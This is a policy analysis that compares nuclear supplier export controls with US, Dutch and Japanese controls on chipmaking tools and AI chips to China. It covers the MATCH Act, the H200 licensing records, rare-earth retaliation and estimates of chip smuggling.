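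Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they try to stop this competition. Their best method is a cartel whose members all refuse to sell the most sensitive plants and all demand the same safeguards. She thinks sanctions, military strikes and threats to abandon an ally work less well on their own, because a determined state can replace what it has lost as long as someone will sell to it. Because a cartel needs cooperation, her theory predicts that controls will be strongest when there is only one superpower and weakest when several great powers are intense rivals.

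The history is broadly consistent with export controls having slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Seven states acquired them from 1945 to 1974, when suppliers could sell enrichment and reprocessing technology with few restrictions. Only two acquired them from 1975 to 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to coordinate export rules. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its own.

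These totals make the change in 1975 look larger than it was. The United States and the Soviet Union built their bombs before the commercial nuclear market emerged in the 1950s, and Britain's programme grew out of its wartime work with the Americans. Excluding those three, one state acquired the bomb about every six years from 1950 to 1974 (four in total), compared with one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. Other things also changed around that time. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970.

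Sales records are better evidence of the cartel's effect. Gheorghe recorded who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the cartel formed, and most later nuclear sales were of reactors under safeguards. Smugglers helped Pakistan and North Korea, but she considers the black market much less important than the legal one. The cartel therefore probably made the most dangerous equipment harder to buy, though we cannot tell from the number of nuclear states how many bombs it prevented.

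Her argument also explains why the Trust's 97% share achieved so little. The Soviet Union was a great power outside the arrangement and could take uranium from territory its army occupied, so nobody could stop it by refusing to sell. After 1975, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smaller states that still needed foreign equipment. Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase again as more great powers emerge and find it harder to cooperate.

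Nuclear supply controls became stronger after the United States lost its near-monopoly on enrichment. There were more suppliers by then, but the two superpowers agreed on what none of them should sell, and from 1991 the United States, as the only remaining superpower, could tighten the rules further. Market share is therefore a poor guide to whether governments now have more leverage over AI than they ever had over nuclear weapons. A supplier group that excludes China may be able to keep advanced chips from smaller states, but China's position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1945, because it has the resources of a great power and strong reasons to build its own supply.

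## How nuclear suppliers coordinated, and how the United States, the Netherlands and Japan do

Gheorghe credits the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a suppliers' cartel, with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. It began with seven governments in 1975 and now has 48. Since 2022 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to coordinate in a similar way over the machines that make advanced chips.

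The nuclear suppliers took 17 years to agree on their most important rules. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had a first set of rules for chip equipment within a year, but it left large gaps. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would press the Netherlands and Japan to close them.

### A group formed after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. No international inspectors monitored the reactor, because Canada had agreed to provide it before the IAEA existed. Suppliers were already drawing up a common list of nuclear goods through the Zangger Committee. But the committee's job was to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and would not accept controls based on it.

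Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff therefore wanted a forum outside the treaty. As Stewart recounts in *Finally a functional regime* (2025), the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. When the group published its guidelines in 1978, it had 15 members, four of them communist states.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as a voluntary association with no treaty, secretariat or general budget. Its guidelines aren't legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own exports. In the United States, the Department of Energy regulates nuclear know-how, the Commerce Department regulates dual-use goods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear equipment and material, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

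The group calls its list of goods made for nuclear use the trigger list, because selling anything on it triggers IAEA inspection in the buyer's country. The buyer's government must also promise to use the goods peacefully, protect them from theft and ask permission before passing on the most sensitive ones. For dual-use goods, the seller's government should refuse a licence if the buyer wants them for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel plant, or if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up in one.

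*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko) describes a "no undercut" rule for dual-use goods. If Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a suspicious buyer, it notifies the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Japan must then consult Germany before approving an essentially identical sale. Japan may still approve the sale, but it has to tell the group.

No member can block another's export, but any member can block a new rule, because the group decides by consensus. If each of *n* governments independently accepts a proposal with probability *q*, the chance that all of them accept is:

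P = qⁿ

If each government independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, a figure chosen for illustration, all seven governments in a group would agree about 70% of the time, and all 48 in a larger group less than 9%. Real governments influence one another, so the odds depend heavily on a few important members, of which France was the most important in the 1970s.

### France and the years without meetings

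The main dispute was about full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only the goods it has imported. Without them, a country can run an inspected imported reactor while making bomb material in an uninspected plant of its own.

In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. France refused because it regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and didn't want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, in which each ally could veto the others' sales. Britain considered a compromise that would have required inspections at any plant that inspected material had passed through. American officials doubted that the French would like this any better. In November 1975, France accepted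 guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards.

President Carter, who took office in 1977, was more concerned with stopping the spread of reprocessing plants. His administration succeeded in persuading France to cancel one it had agreed to build in Pakistan, but it moved the wider argument to an international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later described that decision to Stewart as a way of putting the issue off. The suppliers held a full meeting in September 1977 and, apart from one working group in 1978, did not meet again until 1991. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue, but France objected that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them.

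### Pakistan, Iraq and the exception for India

Pakistan built its enrichment programme largely from goods the group did not control. One was the inverter, a device that changes the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and many factory machines use ordinary inverters, while centrifuges need ones that run at an unusually high frequency.

Stewart finds that by 1976 the British government knew Pakistan might be buying inverters for enrichment. Members of the group had discussed such "grey area" goods but had not agreed to control them, and the group soon stopped meeting, so Britain could not raise the matter there. In October 1978, a British trade official who feared damage to ordinary commerce accepted that an export control was the only practical way to stop a sale. Britain then approached other governments one at a time, starting with five countries that it thought made suitable inverters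 and six more that might be able to make them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of 1978.

Stewart thinks the group would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. That seems right, but suppliers lacked more than a forum. Britain took about two years to control its own inverters, which it could have done without anyone else's agreement.

Iraq used the same gap on a larger scale. Although it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it imported dual-use goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. According to *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, a report from PNNL, an American national laboratory, governments had hardly looked at dual-use goods before they discovered Iraq's programme in 1991.

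The discovery led the suppliers to meet again in The Hague in March 1991. In Warsaw in April 1992, they adopted the dual-use list and the no-undercut rule, and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales to states without nuclear weapons. France no longer objected, and it joined the treaty that August. In 2004, the group added a "catch-all" rule that governments should also require a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

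These cases qualify Gheorghe's finding that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. The early group made complete plants hard to buy, but Pakistan and Iraq could still buy the parts, which the group did not systematically control until 1992.

The group later weakened one of its new rules for India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation. India had nuclear weapons and had not accepted full-scope safeguards. The United States pressed for an exemption so that it could trade with India, and some members were reluctant, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. But all the members agreed in September 2008. Their statement, reproduced in *India NSG Exemption* (2008), allows members to sell India nuclear goods for inspected civil sites. India in turn committed to national export controls that match the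 group's lists. Requiring every member's consent to change a rule protects it less when the most powerful member wants the change.

### The chip-equipment controls, step by step

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early case for a similar arrangement in chipmaking. Its paper *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* called lithography the main chokepoint in China's chip supply chain and recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict it together. American and Japanese firms dominated the next most useful chokepoints, which were the tools for depositing films, etching them and checking the results.

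By then the Dutch had already stopped the sale of EUV machines to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter essay by Amuse on X, gives this account of how it happened. A Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and too little of the machine was American for Washington to block the sale. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

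In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools by its own companies, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and asked its allies to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in principle late that year, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*, and the three governments finalised the understanding in January 2023. Japan and the Netherlands then imposed controls under their own laws. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from 23 July 2023. The Netherlands required licences for ASML's most advanced immersion DUV machines from 1 September, without naming China in the rules.

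The Dutch extended their controls in September 2024, when they took over from Washington the licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. From 1 April 2025 the controls also covered some measuring and inspection equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while these rules were phased in. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The controls probably contributed to this buying, because each step gave buyers months of warning and left some machines available to buy.

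The machines also need regular maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines the companies could no longer sell there. Pakistan and Iraq used a similar gap, because governments controlled finished products before they controlled what went into them.

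The United States has not been consistently strict either. ChinaTalk finds no substantive update to the US rules on chips and chipmaking equipment after December 2024. In 2025, President Trump agreed to a one-year suspension of a new rule that extended export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US law can apply to a machine built in the Netherlands in two ways. One depends on the value of the machine's American parts. For most sales to China, a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A €100 million machine with €20 million of such parts would not need a licence under this rule.

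The foreign direct product rule can apply even when a product contains no American parts. It covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from that technology, if the goods are going to a specified country or buyer. The Trump administration used the rule against the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan with American tools and software, so it needed permission from Washington to continue.

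The United States extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The US government can't cancel a Dutch export licence, but the Dutch company ASML depends on American parts, so it could hardly risk ignoring a US order. In 1975, the United States had no comparable legal power over French reprocessing technology and had to rely on persuasion.

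### The bill to make allies match US controls

In April 2026, a group of senators and representatives from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) to end the differences between the three countries' controls by using the foreign direct product rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies (Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and covers all their factories and affiliates. These companies would have trouble getting new machines, spare parts and technical support.

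Under the bill, the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to impose US restrictions on the foreign equipment. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall around the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the full extension.

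Dutch ministers have called this unacceptable. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that no other country would dictate Dutch policy, according to IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill*. The Dutch government prefers to judge exports case by case. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Dutch were focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed".

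They may already have won a concession. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders softened the section on servicing. The bill would now let ASML and other toolmakers maintain restricted machines with US permission, which earlier versions would not have allowed.

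That change could matter more than the ban on new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would get fewer working chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months. A permission requirement lets each US administration decide how much of this leverage to use. Critics of a complete servicing ban say it would push the machines into the hands of Chinese toolmakers, who could take them apart and learn from them.

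### The two arrangements compared

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Chip-equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 48 governments, including Russia and China | United States, Netherlands and Japan |
| Legal basis | Non-binding guidelines and national licensing | An understanding, national licensing and the foreign direct product rule |
| Veto | Any member can block a new rule or member, but not another member's sale | No formal vote, though US law can reach some allied sales |
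| Parts and servicing | Lists cover components, software and know-how, with a catch-all for other goods | US firms may not service advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese firms may |
| Commercial cost | Few refusals, mostly to countries with uninspected nuclear programmes | China provides about 20% of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron |

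The two arrangements differ most clearly in their commercial cost to suppliers. The nuclear group says its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to its latest description of itself, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). A supplier loses little business by refusing a few suspicious buyers, and common conditions protect it from less careful competitors. This is partly why France could accept the 1975 guidelines, which it described as a way to stop exporters from gaining a commercial advantage over one another.

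Chip-equipment makers, by contrast, have to give up sales to one of their largest customers. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, according to Zhang. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year. Equipment makers also fund research partly from Chinese sales, so losing those sales could weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

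The controls also burden companies unevenly. American toolmakers have already lost the right to service China's advanced factories, so they want their foreign competitors to face the same rule. The Dutch answer that the United States is asking ASML to give up business while letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Both complaints are fair, and the three governments have no forum with an agreed procedure for settling them.

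The foreign direct product rule is the strongest reason to think chip suppliers are easier to coordinate than nuclear suppliers were. Under the rule, Washington could override an ally's objections to controls on chip tools within months, while one reluctant ally held up full-scope safeguards for 17 years. Washington would still need the ally's help with enforcement. Dutch officials, for example, license ASML's exports.

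### A rival inside the group, and a rival as its target

The Soviet Union helped found the nuclear suppliers' group, so countries that the West had refused lost an obvious alternative source. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, by contrast, coordinate on chips to hold back China.

The Soviet Union also had good reason to cooperate. Both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the original guidelines applied only to sales to states without them, so they didn't limit either superpower's arsenal. British officials in the 1970s noted that the Soviet Union was generally tough on proliferation.

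Including the Soviet Union sometimes made it harder for nuclear suppliers to coordinate. Britain did not approach Moscow about Pakistan's inverters in 1978 because it feared that the Soviet Union would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly to avoid exposing its talks with that country to Soviet officials. Chip controls might have met worse problems in a forum that included a rival. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on dual-use technology, also works by consensus, and Russia is a member, so it can block new controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could agree on chipmaking tools in 2023 without Russian or Chinese consent.

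France, rather than the Soviet Union, caused the worst deadlock in the nuclear group, and the main resistance to stricter chip controls today also comes from an ally. But China has more influence over the suppliers than Pakistan had. It is a major customer of every large chip toolmaker and can retaliate against European companies, while Pakistan couldn't do much economic harm to France or West Germany.

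China's absence from the chip group leaves no immediate gap, because China has no machine of its own that can replace ASML's immersion scanners in mass production. If it develops one, it will be a supplier bound by none of the group's rules and could sell to anyone the three members refuse. The Soviet Union was already a principal nuclear supplier in 1974, so Washington had to deal with a rival supplier from the beginning.

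China has been willing to join a suppliers' group when other countries were the target, and it has belonged to the nuclear group since 2004. However, it also sponsors United Nations resolutions that developing countries have used to criticise export controls, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann describe in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025). An agreement to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states might attract China on terms like those Moscow accepted. But members would have to let China buy chips itself, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, and the present controls exist to prevent that.

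## Whether governments that can withhold chips choose to

The United States has restricted China's access to the best AI chips since October 2022. In December 2025 it decided to let China buy some of them. American control of the supply chain had not collapsed, so the decision came mainly from a changed view of how much withholding chips was worth. The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out itself.

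### From a ban to case-by-case licences

The first US rules covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits, so a year later Washington tightened the rules to cover those too, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then made the H20, which was weak enough to sell legally to China.

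The rules measure a chip's power largely by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. Counting in trillions of 16-bit operations gives:

TPP of an H200 ≈ 990 × 16 = 15,840

McGuire puts this at more than six times the figure for the H20.

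The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. In August, President Trump said he might also permit a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50%, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Trump never approved a Blackwell chip for China, but on 8 December he allowed the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had cleared for export there.

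In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began to review them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the main conditions:

- The sale must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
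- The buyer must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

Chinese companies helped edit the security conditions for H200 sales. In early 2026, a senior Commerce Department official sent a draft to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who showed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and then presented their position to US officials. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary of his testimony by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were meant to limit what the buyers could do.

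### Orders, approvals and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips on 19 November 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The table lists the committee's figures alongside others for the same trade. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives the number of orders and the price of $27,000 per chip. The last two rows rely on unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

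| Stage | Chips | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese buyers | more than 2 million H200s | by January 2026 | IFP |
| Applications for US licences | 3.4 million from Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| US approvals | about 880,000 from Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Nvidia's licensed sales | $2.4 billion, or about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each | quarter to 25 October 2026 | Financial Express |
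| Held in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | November 2026 | CNA |
| Received by several large internet companies | about 10,000 H200s each | by November 2026 | CNA |

An approval lets a company sell chips but doesn't show that any were shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (The Standard, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). His statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). It is consistent with the licence records, which end in May and mark the approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

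Deliveries grew after July, but the later figures are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Those sales may also include other chips of the same generation. Nvidia may not have counted most of the H200s as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

Critics objected to the buyers as well as the numbers. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military firms. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 chips, or 31%. But *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, points out that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined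 the Pentagon's list only in June. Tencent, with about 17% of the chips, was the only one of the four on the list when Commerce granted the licences.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason. The day before, the US government had issued a rule on cloud rental and sales through other countries, but the rule left the H200 licences in place.

### The arguments for and against selling

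IFP estimated in March 2026 that the licensing rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Those chips would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. If an AMD chip counts the same as an H200, the approved chips alone come to about 3.5 times China's output. The 89,000 chips implied by Nvidia's quarterly sales come to only about a third of that output. Washington was therefore willing to let China have far more computing power than deliveries appear to have given it.

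The main argument for selling is that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, which would gain revenue and customers who are used to its software. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

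McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to take Nvidia's place. Even on generous assumptions, he expected Huawei's 2026 output to have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

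Supporters of sales also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. That argument was stronger before 2022, when Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. Selling China a million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, which is less than 3% of the $1 trillion or more that Huang expected Nvidia to sell of its two newer generations of chips through 2027. Nvidia also already had more demand than it could meet.

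Because supply is short, new chips for China can also mean fewer for American customers. An H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 carries eight stacks of the same kind, so if memory is the limit:

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s forgone

Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

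This objection applies to new production. IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would deprive American buyers, who had largely moved on to newer chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March 2026, so it could have filled most of the approved orders without making any more. The increase in China's computing power is therefore a better reason to refuse sales from stock than the risk of depriving American buyers.

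Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed a compromise in 2025. The United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best that China could produce in quantity, and it would raise this performance limit as Chinese chips improved. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much better hardware. But the plan would also need to limit how many chips are sold, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

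### China's limits on buying American chips

The argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology holds only if Beijing allows that dependence. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. McGuire thought the ban was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, and IFP thought it might be.

Later events suggest bargaining was not the only reason. Trump approved the much better H200, but Beijing still restricted imports. CNA cites a July report by The Information, a technology publication, that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be below 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run the finished models. This looks like industrial policy, since it admits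 foreign chips for the work where they are most useful and reserves other demand for Chinese suppliers.

Chinese companies would buy more AI chips if they could. By the end of October 2026, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that US rules allow.

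For much of 2026, the Chinese government restricted Chinese companies' access to H200s more tightly than the United States did. Washington could have threatened to stop H200 sales, which would have hurt those companies somewhat, but Beijing had already shown it would accept some of that harm to protect its own chip industry.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which are metals used in powerful magnets, and other minerals such as gallium. The United States and China agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals.

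The bargain appears to have kept the Commerce Department from blacklisting more Chinese companies. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" and said that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to an export blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters' sources said the department had delayed listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

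But China's mineral supplies did not give it a veto over US chip restrictions. Washington issued the November rule three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that on 24 November China nevertheless extended its pause on restricting gallium, germanium and antimony. It says Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said no further chip restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Each government seems to expect that another step would do it more harm than good.

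The pause on rare-earth restrictions is shorter, expiring on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. Trump said in November that the United States would have everything it needed within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If he is right, China will soon lose much of this leverage. But he gave no evidence, and American officials were still complaining that month about slow deliveries of Chinese magnets.

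### Atoms for Peace

The United States made a similar change with nuclear technology. A 1946 law barred it from sharing the technology even with allies. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace programme, and a 1954 law allowed American companies to export reactors and fuel. The government wanted to win influence in neutral countries before the Soviet Union did, and American manufacturers wanted customers. The United States supplied research reactors to Iran, Pakistan and Israel, among others. It also sold India heavy water for the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

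The United States sold reactors and fuel but kept its enrichment technology to itself. Under the H200 policy, Washington likewise sells finished chips to China but still restricts the machines that make them. China is less likely to become dependent than buyers of American reactor fuel were, because it already has a chip industry and is protecting it.

Civil and military uses are also harder to separate for chips than for nuclear materials. Most power-reactor fuel cannot be used in a bomb without further processing, but an H200 that trains a commercial model can train a military one unaltered. None of the main licence conditions provides for inspections of Chinese data centres to check which kind of model the chips are training.

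American policy on finished chips has also been easier to reverse than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, which change only by consensus. The United States needed no other government's consent to ban the H20, allow it again three months later and then approve a chip more than six times as powerful.

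## Smuggling, transshipment and stockpiling of AI chips

Chinese companies also get American AI chips without a licence. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

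Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. For example, a company in Malaysia or Singapore buys servers, tells the manufacturer it will use them there, and then sends them to China. Moving goods through a third country to their real destination is called transshipment. The US did not require a licence for the first sale until November 2026, when it began requiring them for several transit countries.

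Demand in China for American AI chips is strong. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that of 22 notable models built entirely in China and whose hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese law doesn't forbid the resale of chips that the United States restricts, so sellers can advertise them. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three online marketplaces in China.

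### Counting the chips that left lawful channels

Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips in two ways, from chips that left the legal supply chain and from chips on sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree because a smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

For the first estimate, Epoch collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 and left out attempts known to have failed. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the total, and no court has ruled on either.

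In the larger case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, in March 2026 with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors allege that he and others arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room for so many, and that most of the servers went on to China. They trace only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The full amount would be equal to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

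The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing processors, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Because the gap doesn't show where the chips went, Epoch allows that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

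The best-proven case is much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty. Epoch counts 1,776 of the company's H100s as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch has to guess how much smuggling comes to light:

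smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch used a computer simulation, but simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the last term. Take the middle of its range for Supermicro (75%) and for Megaspeed (50%), count the smaller cases in full, and multiply everything by the 80% accuracy that it assumes for such reports:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100-equivalents

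| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after discounting the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

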